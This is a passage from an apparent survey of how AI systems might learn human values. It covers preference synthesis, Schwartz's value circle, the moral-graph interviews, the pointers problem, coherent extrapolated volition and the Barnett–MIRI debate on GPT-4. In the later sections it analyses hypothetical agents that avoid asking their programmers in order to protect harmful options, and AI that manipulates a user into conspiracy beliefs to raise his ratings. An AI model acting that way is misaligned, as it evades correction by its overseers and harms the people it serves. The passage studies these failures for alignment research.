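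As Turchin and Denkenberger summarise his proposal, a learner would identify a person's preferences, combine them into a utility function, and check that the result isn't terribly wrong. In the simplest version, each preference contributes to the score of an outcome in proportion to a weight:

U(outcome) = w₁ · u₁(outcome) + w₂ · u₂(outcome) + …

Here u₁ is the score that the first partial preference gives the outcome, and w₁ is that preference's weight. The weights depend on things like how strongly the person feels, and on the person's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to be less jealous.

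Armstrong's agenda assumes that when someone's mental model ranks one situation above another, that ranking counts as something they want. This is the kind of normative assumption that his own theorem shows is needed. Turchin and Denkenberger object to his earlier idea of relying on regret, because some people might regret everything they do.

A learner would need to find these mental models, either in the brain, where they are not labeled, or by asking people about brief hypothetical situations. But the gamblers in Las Vegas ranked the same bets in opposite orders depending on which question they were asked, so the wording of a hypothetical could produce the preference it was meant to reveal.

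Combining the preferences is also difficult. Armstrong gives the example of someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who predictably wants, every year, to survive until the next. At ninety-nine they can't satisfy both preferences. Depending on how the two are weighted, the combined preferences favor dying at a hundred or living indefinitely, and the person's thoughts may not determine which weighting is right.

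Armstrong accepts that the method has no uniquely correct result. He aims for an adequate utility function, one that preserves enough of what a person cares about to avoid disaster. This standard is sensible if many ways of combining preferences lead to similar outcomes. If they don't, the outcome will depend heavily on the choice of weights, and the final check will depend on someone else's idea of what is terribly wrong.

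### Ten values in a circle

Psychologists were asking people about their values long before anyone wanted to teach values to an AI. The best-known theory of values comes from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines them as broad goals that serve as guiding principles in a person's life and differ in importance. His 1992 version lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people close to you, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature.

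The ten values form a circle because pursuing one helps or hinders others. Neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. Schwartz tested this by asking people to rate several dozen items, such as "freedom" and "social order", for their importance as guiding principles. He then plotted the items, placing those with correlated ratings close together. If the theory is right, the ten values should occupy neighbouring regions of the plot in the predicted order.

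Schwartz's first tests covered 20 countries. By 1995 he and Lilach Sagiv had 88 samples from 40 countries, and most of them roughly matched the circle. Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) also found broad agreement about which values matter most. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest in national averages, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. This pattern appeared in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries and among schoolteachers in 56. No other account here has evidence on this scale. But the evidence is mainly about how people describe themselves, and people in the same country can differ widely even when national averages are similar.

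The survey predicts behaviour better for some values than for others. Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that express them. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social norms hide some of the connection. If everyone in an office helps a colleague who has dropped her papers, helping is weak evidence of who values benevolence most.

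Questionnaire answers are much easier to collect than a map of the hypothalamus, which makes this account attractive to engineers. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, recommend it as a starting point because it treats values as a system whose parts support or oppose one another. They also explain that it isn't enough, because people can appeal to the same value and still disagree. One person may defend a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, while another opposes it because its smoke is bad for the community. An AI could not work out from their ratings which of them it should agree with, or what either would say about a cleaner factory with fewer jobs.

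They propose connecting abstract values to concrete definitions that suit each context. This would help, but most of the information a value learner needs would then be in the concrete definitions. The ten ratings would describe a person's general outlook but not what they want in a particular situation, much as you can know that someone likes spicy food without knowing what they want for dinner.

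### What people attend to when they choose

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also ask people about their values, but look for answers specific enough to guide a chatbot. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes. They define a value as a set of such criteria that a person tends to use together in a certain kind of choice.

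This makes a word like "honesty" more precise by separating the different values people use it for. One person pays attention to how strong the evidence is for what they are saying. Another pays attention to whether their words feel true to themselves, even when speaking up is risky.

In the trial, 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, or what they had paid attention to when making a similar choice themselves. It then wrote a "values card" listing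 these considerations, which the participant could edit. The researchers report that 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including some who began by saying "Abortion is murder".

Participants then read short stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each context, the researchers used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values.

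Suppose that people think "offer several viewpoints" is wiser than either "give her the facts" or "quote scripture", and that "help her find her own view" is wiser than "offer several viewpoints". With PageRank's usual damping factor of 0.85, and a basic score of 1 for each value, the scores are:

- give her the facts, and quote scripture: 1 each
- offer several viewpoints: 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7
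- help her find her own view: 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3

The last value wins with only one arrow, even though "offer several viewpoints" has two. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals.

They hoped this method would identify expertise without anyone having to choose the experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose under PageRank as more people took part, but fell slightly when values were ranked by direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only about 13 of those 60 conversations (22 per cent) produced that value.

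About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In another test, they were about as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3 per cent) as cards written for their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values generalise. But the software had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, so participants saw the cards from other questions that were most likely to seem relevant. The result also fits less well with the claim that the cards give specific guidance for specific contexts.

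A more fundamental worry is that GPT-4 may have helped create the values it recorded. In the experiments on choice blindness, many people defended moral opinions they had not expressed, so a person's approval of a card isn't strong evidence that they held the value before the interview. The judgements about wisdom have the same problem, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A fairer test would also include each story in reverse, to see whether people rejected it.

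Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this bias and hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. They could also argue that an interview succeeds if it helps people work out what matters to them, even if it changes them, as friends and teachers do. That defence is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell clarification from persuasion, and a person's satisfaction afterwards can't distinguish the two.

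All three later joined a larger group that made the case for such methods in general. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) continue Zhi-Xuan's case against preferences and also criticise the newer practice of giving a language model its values as plain text. A language model told to "be helpful" may give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the text doesn't specify which it should do. They prefer "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value. Such a model might require that a value be part of living well, be connected to real practices, or improve on an earlier value by correcting something the earlier one missed.

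One could object that whoever sets these restrictions imposes their own values on everyone else. Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict only the form of values, as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. But their own example of something to exclude is "acquiring wealth", which a miser could value for its own sake, so the rule affects content too. The restriction is a normative assumption, though it may be a good one. They concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical", and the trial with 500 Americans remains one of their main examples.

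The "full stack" in the title refers to institutions as well as AI systems. A user's wish for connection becomes "engagement" for a recommendation system, "daily active users" for the company and "quarterly revenue" for the market. An assistant that understood its user perfectly would still have to compete with products built to hold her attention. Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much their customers benefit. This would require a measure of benefit that companies couldn't easily game, and nobody has one yet.

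### Someone who wants to stop checking their phone

Suppose Nadia checks her phone eighty times a day, rarely enjoys what she finds, and tells her AI assistant that she wants to stop. Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger include in their survey, would say that she *wants* to check but neither *likes* nor *approves of* checking. They propose measuring wanting by choices, liking by facial expressions or questionnaires, and approving by what people say. The six accounts differ in which of these they explain and in whether they give the assistant a reason to help Nadia stop.

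| Account | What it would find in Nadia | What it offers for deciding whether to help her stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and Hay | Seeking drives the checking, perhaps with some fear of separation | Nothing in the list of emotions |
| Byrnes | The thought of a friendly message is rewarding in itself | Nothing in the circuits, which may drive both sides |
| Pope and Turner | An influence that becomes active when she is bored and the phone is within reach | A way to weaken the habit, but no reason to |
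| Armstrong | Many small preferences, including a wish not to want the phone | The weights, including the weight of that wish |
| Schwartz | High ratings for self-direction and benevolence, say | Too little, since checking could express either |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | What she looks for in time well spent | The rule that only criteria she cherishes count |

On Byrnes's account, the same drive may lead Nadia both to check her phone and to want to stop. She may check it because she hopes that someone likes her, and want to stop because she would like to be the kind of person her friends admire. If so, the assistant can't take her side by favouring one drive over another.

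Shard theory leads to the most practical advice. If Nadia's urge depends on boredom and having a phone within reach, leaving the phone in another room should weaken it more than a lecture would. But an app maker could use the same knowledge to strengthen the habit by sending a notification whenever she seems bored.

Under Armstrong's method, the assistant may help her stop checking, depending on how the designers treat her meta-preference. Suppose her wish to know who has written has a weight of 5 and her wish to finish her book has a weight of 4, so checking outweighs finishing the book. If her wish to be free of the urge halves the urge's weight to 2.5, the assistant helps her stop. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5, the assistant hands her the phone.

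The interview gives clearer support for stopping. If asked about an evening she was glad of, Nadia might say that she noticed when a friend was about to admit something difficult, and waited. A card about such evenings would not mention checking her phone. Edelman and colleagues want this result, since they hope that a richer representation of values will make it harder to mistake addictive scrolling for real connection. They get it because they decided in advance that compulsions aren't values, and most people in Nadia's position would probably agree.

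Suppose Nadia's father goes into hospital, and she picks up her phone just as often to see whether her sister has sent news. Her eighty checks a day would look the same in a record of her behaviour, and her answers to Schwartz's survey would probably not change. An interviewer could discover the difference by asking what she was looking for. An assistant relying on last month's values card would need to know to ask again before hiding the phone.

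## Extending values to new situations, conflicts and change

Nadia's values card was accurate when she approved it, but within a month her father's illness had made it a poor guide. Changed circumstances can create the same problem for legal systems. Sotala gives an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Hardly anyone had a reason to ask how far up that went until aircraft arrived and a farmer could in principle forbid airlines to cross his fields. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that "common sense revolts at the idea" of exposing every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits, as the old rule would have done.

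Sotala guesses that the new rule seemed right because it took very little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A value learner could reach that judgement only if it knew why people had wanted the right. Suppose one farmer wanted it to stop his neighbours building over his roof. An aircraft at 10,000 metres doesn't harm him, though one that flies just above his chimney every night might. If another farmer valued owning the sky for its own sake, both aircraft would wrong him. An accurate list of what the two farmers valued in 1900 could still contain the same entry for both.

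### Working out values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the difficulty of predicting values that a person's past behavior doesn't reveal the value generalization problem. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never encountered one, so nothing he has done could reveal this preference. Statistical methods can predict some of these values, as when Spotify predicts that a listener will enjoy an unfamiliar band. But they need many similar cases, so they work badly for situations peculiar to one person and not at all for events without precedent. An AI system has to predict more of these values as the range of things it can affect grows.

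People easily fill gaps in what they know about others' values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from things the cousin presumably cares about, such as health. He argues that human values have a rational structure, because people value many things as means to other things they value.

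He starts from Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models that infer a person's desires and beliefs together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. An observer who knows Ben's tastes thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he likes anchovies. If he likes them, there is a 50 per cent chance that he would take the tin. If he doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance that he would take it by mistake, thinking it was tuna. After seeing him take it, the observer should still think it about twice as likely that Ben made a mistake as that he likes anchovies.

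De Font-Reaulx proposes extending this kind of inference so that it also runs from one value to another. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value the person gets from x if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't, calculated from the person's own beliefs about how o affects x.

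His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she believes the injection cuts her risk from 30 per cent to 10. Its impact is −10 − (−30) = 20. If she dislikes needles, so r is −5, the injection is worth 15 to her and she has it. If she thought she was immune, the impact would be 0 and she wouldn't have it.

An observer can also infer values from choices. Someone who knows Miriam's beliefs and that she values the needle at −5, and sees her have the injection, can infer that flu is worth −25 or less to her, because a 20-point drop in risk outweighed the needle. The observer can then predict how she would value things she has never heard of. For example, a painless spray that cut the risk by 25 points, to 5 per cent, would be worth at least 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 to her.

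Standard inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, and so miss that she wants to avoid flu. A system acting on that inference might go on vaccinating her after flu had died out. De Font-Reaulx attributes this error to utility functions, which can represent that she values both vaccination and avoiding flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

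He goes further and says it is false that human values are irreducibly complex, but his argument doesn't establish that. A chain of reasons has to stop at things people value for their own sake, and the formula doesn't limit how many of those there are. His own examples of what people value include fast cars, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. If we know that a fan wants Liverpool to score, we can predict that she wants their striker to be fit, but little else about her would help us predict that she wants Liverpool to score. He also cites neuroscience in which the brain computes expected value in a common currency, but Hayden and Niv dispute that interpretation. Some values also persist after the reasons for them are gone. A model that derived a woman's honesty from her parents' praise might wrongly predict that she would become less honest after they died.

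Nobody has measured what share of their values people derive this way. The method probably works best where nearly everyone agrees, since an aversion to scorpions, flu and global catastrophe follows from a few widely shared values. Getting those cases right would be a real gain for safety. The method helps less when there is a conflict between things people value for their own sake, such as one farmer's sky and other people's travel.

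### Values about things that may not exist

The formula uses a person's own beliefs, which can be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone to smoke if he smokes only because he thinks it harmless. That smoker could at least learn that smoking is harmful. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* describes a harder case, in which the thing a person values may not appear in a better account of the world.

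Wentworth treats a person as an ideal reasoner with a model of the world. Most of that model consists of *latent variables*, things the reasoner infers rather than observes, such as other people's feelings. Human values are mostly about these variables. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. She wants it to be true, and merely believing it would not be enough.

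This undermines some obvious ways of asking people what they want. An AI might show people pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. Suppose one world contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, people will rank that world no lower than the others. If some pictures show mass graves on the news, the AI may learn only that people prefer worlds where genocide goes unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead assumes that they can foresee the consequences, but a premodern thinker, for example, could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

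The AI therefore has to aim at whatever a person's concept refers to in the world, but some concepts refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain nothing that the value refers to. Sotala's definition has the same problem, because a concept can carry strong feeling whether or not it corresponds to anything real.

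Learning that ghosts don't exist, and so can't be unhappy, doesn't settle what should happen to the values that depended on them. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, describes a community whose members explain honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives as ways of pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. A member who learns that there are no ghosts could keep these values and drop the explanation. She could drop everything the ghosts had supported, leaving her with things like beauty, dancing and physical pleasure. Or she could try to work out which values she would have come to hold anyway. De Font-Reaulx's formula, applied literally, favours dropping any value that came entirely from the ghosts, even not murdering relatives, because such a value has no impact once the ghosts are gone.

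The follow-up also gives the more ordinary example of depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of those symptoms might have no variable for depression, but it should not then persuade everyone that depression has disappeared. The post suggests that an AI should use models that people believe track what they care about. For example, a patient can reasonably trust an outstanding psychiatrist more than herself to judge how depressed she is.

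That seems right for depression. The believer in ghosts is worse off, because she may not trust her own reaction to the news or know whose judgement to trust instead. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that people have often had to revise their picture of the world, and proposes that an AI learn which ways of revising it they endorse.

### Where reflection ends

Sotala suspects that reflection doesn't always lead to the same conclusions, which would make it harder to learn how people reflect. When someone comes to feel that one side of a dilemma is right, the intuitions supporting the other side may weaken, which could lead the person to decide against them in the next dilemma too.

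Suppose Ruth has two decisions to make about her elderly father. He has said that he doesn't want to hear his diagnosis, and he insists on living alone although he keeps falling. The strengths of her intuitions, invented for this example, are 6 for honesty, 5 for respecting his wishes and 4 for his safety. In each dilemma, the stronger intuition prevails and the weaker one loses half its strength.

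| What she considers first | What she considers next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis: honesty (6) beats his wishes (5), which fall to 2.5 | Living alone: safety (4) beats his wishes (2.5) | She tells him, and he moves into a care home |
| Living alone: his wishes (5) beat safety (4), which falls to 2 | The diagnosis: honesty (6) beats his wishes (5) | She tells him, and he stays in his own home |

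Sotala offers the weakening as a conjecture and cites no experiment on it. If he is right, which question a value learner raises first may determine where Ruth's father lives. The learner could avoid this by comparing all her intuitions at their original strengths, but then she could never learn anything about one dilemma by reflecting on another.

For such cases, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where people's wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never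 justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky does not count the murder as something Fred really wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

He describes three ways in which the extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* means that its result is unpredictable, *muddle* means that it contradicts itself, and *distance* means that it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Ruth's two endings are a case of spread. Where humanity's choices show a lot of spread, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait. He also wants distant extrapolations to count more as grounds for forbidding things than for requiring them. If our remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them.

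Sotala's value learner can carry out a plan or nudge a person's moral development only if doing so is acceptable by that person's present values. This protects Fred from being overruled by a version of himself he wouldn't recognise. But present values may be terrible. Yudkowsky notes that people don't have to be very old to remember black passengers riding at the back of the bus, and he expects later generations to be appalled by something that seems normal now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that AI assistants strongly aligned with users' past preferences will fall further out of step with society as it changes.

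The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. Yudkowsky wants each person's volition extrapolated in the way that person would wish, and Sotala lets people's present values endorse how those values develop. They differ over how far an AI may go beyond what someone would accept today. Yudkowsky thinks that someone extrapolating a friend's wishes should stop where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. He allows an AI to go further, but it would have to extrapolate far better than people do, and nobody could check a long extrapolation just by asking the person concerned.

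### Learners that gain by changing the answer

A system that learns its values while acting on them can have an incentive not to learn. In Armstrong's example of motivated value selection, an agent assigns equal probability to the view that baking cakes is right and the view that killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which view is right before it acts.

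Suppose the agent's designers carelessly made it judge its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people and expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one, which is worth 0.5 by its present values, or hearing "death" and killing three people, which is worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. The designers can fix this by making the agent score each future by the values that turn out to be right in it. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

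The repaired agent can still go wrong if it has worked out in advance that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, since it will bake one cake and value only cakes. Not asking is still worth 1.5, since the agent remains undecided, so it deliberately avoids asking. Armstrong proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the average probability the agent expects to give to any candidate set of values. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is right, and gains nothing by not asking. The condition also has to hold given any particular fact. Otherwise the agent could gain by avoiding a message such as "the right option is the harder one", which on average favours neither cake nor death.

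This stops an agent from steering its own conclusions about a fixed fact. But if the right values are whatever a person ends up with, an AI can change which values are right by changing the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can change it.

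In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective. Planning fewer steps ahead removes some bad incentives but not all, because clickbait gets clicks immediately.

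They compare eight objectives and find fault with every one. Six of them illustrate the range, using the example of Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Whose rating counts | What the AI does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him | Changing his mind can pay |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
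| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| The Bob who would have existed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop better preferences than he would have had anyway |
| One privileged Bob | Depends on which Bob | Somebody has to choose him |
| Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | May rule out doing anything |

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as "privileged". Relying on people's starting preferences doesn't remove an AI's incentive to change people. For example, if Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

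*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, which is how they would have developed under some reference policy. If Bob would pick a conspiracy video 5 per cent of the time under the baseline and 35 per cent with the system, the gap is 30 percentage points. A cap would slow his conversion, but it would also slow Ruth's recovery if her therapy worked quickly. The choice of baseline also depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

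Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case that looks benign. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with therapy that Ruth dreads and is later glad of, every number could stay the same.

### Which values deserve weight

Most people would approve of Ruth's therapy and object to what happened to Bob, so they must be using some standard besides how Ruth and Bob feel at each moment. One candidate is where a value came from. Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking with a pill. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill. Philosophers have used them against the desire for retribution, egoism and favouring our own species.

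Dale and Saad argue that such arguments can count against moral beliefs even if morality depends only on people's attitudes, in which case there may seem to be nothing to debunk. Suppose moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would settle into after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning about evolution would lead her to give up that belief on reflection, the evidence about evolution counts against it.

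The same argument provides a good defense of the empirical account, because how people reflect is also a fact about them. Some give up a feeling when they learn where it came from, and others defer to an expert or a tradition. Dale and Saad note that if people prefer an AI to take debunking arguments into account, an AI aligned with their preferences has to do so. Psychologists could study these standards by telling people the likely origin of a feeling and seeing whether they still stand by it. A value learner could then use the results to account for how people reflect on their cravings and fears, rather than just adding them up.

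But standards of reflection conflict just as other values do. Ruth may discount a fear that comes from one bad night and trust a fear that her mother shares, and her fear of Mill Lane could fit both descriptions. Some standards also forbid the reflection that might improve them. A man might want revenge, accept that evolution explains why, and believe that only cowards talk themselves out of it. Psychology could fully describe his wish, its origin and his contempt for second thoughts, but an AI would still need a normative assumption to decide whether that contempt should count, even though it is sincere.

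## Whether language models make a definition unnecessary

If someone describes the man who wants revenge to a chatbot today and asks how a good friend would treat him, the answer will probably be sensible, even though nobody gave the chatbot a definition of values or a theory of reflection. If a machine can learn human judgements without either, perhaps a value learner doesn't need a definition.

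A language model predicts text by giving every possible next word a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −ln(probability of the actual next word). Suppose a passage reads "When Ruth found out that her sister had read her diary, she felt" and the next word is "betrayed". A model that has learned only how common each word is might give "betrayed" a probability of 0.1 per cent, for a penalty of 6.9, while one that also captures how people feel about their diaries might give it 30 per cent, for a penalty of 1.2. Over a vast amount of text, training therefore favours models that represent what people resent, admire and forgive.

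People also often write about which of their actions they regret, information that a record of Pete's trips to the kitchen doesn't include. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because writing is behaviour too, and treating expressions of regret as sincere is a normative assumption. But a model trained on text has millions of examples of people applying such assumptions, so nobody has to list the assumptions themselves.

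A model trained only to predict text learns to continue both a bigot's speech and a judge's ruling, so prediction alone doesn't select anyone's values. Developers select among them afterwards through RLHF and similar training, which rewards some answers over others.

### What Barnett argued

In 2023, many people asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, should make researchers more optimistic about alignment. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that it should, for a fairly narrow reason.

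He begins with two stories that Yudkowsky and Soares used to explain the problem. In one, someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a wish-granting device throws her out. In the other, from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Both requests leave out things the person cares about.

Barnett separates two tasks: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function. He argues that researchers at MIRI used to expect both to be hard, and that GPT-4 had brought the first close to a solution.

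Barnett argues that people can *use* GPT-4's understanding of human values. An AI that understood human values might still lie about them or stay silent, but anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and read its judgment. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a successor's judgments as an adequate "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

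He uses "adequate" to mean about as good as a human. He considers a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the story of the burning building, which is about capturing the judgements the wisher would make. He takes the complexity of value to show only that an AI has to learn values instead of having them written in by hand.

Barnett restated the argument a year later because many readers had misunderstood it. He wrote that around 2015 people expected an AI to pursue any assigned goal to a destructive extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

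Barnett makes a broader claim in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He accepts that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour is real and generalises well. He adds that this doesn't immediately show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align. The narrow argument could hold even if this broader claim were false.

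### How Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had not believed since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting the right content into an AI's preferences, and that this was harder because human values contain so much detail. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, since both improve a part that was never the main obstacle. Soares pointed out that he had already written, in the abstract of his paper on value learning, that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

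Both were mostly answering a claim that Barnett had disowned. Another commenter came closer to his position by imagining a very short piece of code that queries GPT about what is good. If that works, designers no longer have to write all the detail of human values into the AI's goal, because the goal can refer to GPT's answer instead. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary.

Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that it would take equally little code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. People capable of ordinary moral judgement have always been available, so he asked how a machine that matches them helps with alignment.

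One advantage of language models, which Bensinger mentions as a possibility, is that they can supply far more judgements than people can. Training a system may take millions of judgements about new situations, more than anyone could collect by phone, and developers already use language models to grade other models' answers. Making ordinary judgements easier to obtain is a real gain, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

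The dispute about what MIRI used to believe is harder to settle. Barnett found a passage from 2017, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written, about the search for a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return the universe's true value. According to the passage, every formal proposal for learning such a function had quickly failed. This gives Barnett some support, though such a function would require far more than an ordinary person's judgement. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well before it matched people at science. Barnett himself says that what anyone believed ten years ago matters much less than which arguments are correct today.

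The argument about GPT-4 conflates three questions: what a model has learned, whether anyone could safely optimise its stated judgement, and whether its behaviour follows that judgement. An accountant can know the rules and explain them well to clients while breaking them himself. The evidence on each question has to be considered separately.

### How closely models match people's judgements

Language models match people well on ordinary moral questions. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between a GPT-4 predecessor's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. This is impressive, but it overstates the agreement. When scenarios range from kindness to cruelty, a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the obvious cases right, and averages hide disagreement between people.

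In a later study, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. This supports Barnett's comparison with an ordinary person, although participants may have been rating how well the advice was written.

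The moral advice a model gives can also depend on how the question is worded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave several leading models and representative samples of Americans the same dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias the people did not share. Such a model might say no if Ruth asked whether she should tell her father his diagnosis, and also say no if she asked whether she should keep it from him.

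Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused both biases. So the training through which developers choose whose judgements a model expresses can also add errors that people don't make.

Cultural differences raise a further difficulty. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models dilemmas about whom a car should spare, in more than 100 languages. The models' agreement with human answers from a very large international survey varied considerably between languages. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that changing a survey's format could change which culture a model appeared to resemble, and that instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular culture had erratic effects.

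Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may be more consistent. But when people disagree, even a perfectly consistent model would have to express somebody's judgements, and the standard "about as good as an ordinary person" doesn't specify whose.

### Predicting choices without explaining them

All of these studies concern what people *say* is right. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) instead describes Centaur, a model trained to predict what people do. Binz and colleagues took a language model made by Meta and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' own models did. It still did well when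 the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets in a version of the two-screen game that Daw and colleagues had used to study habits.

Centaur is a small step towards the complete lookup table in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and it has the same limitation. A version trained on Pete's life could predict when he would eat doughnuts without showing whether he loves them or is giving in to temptation.

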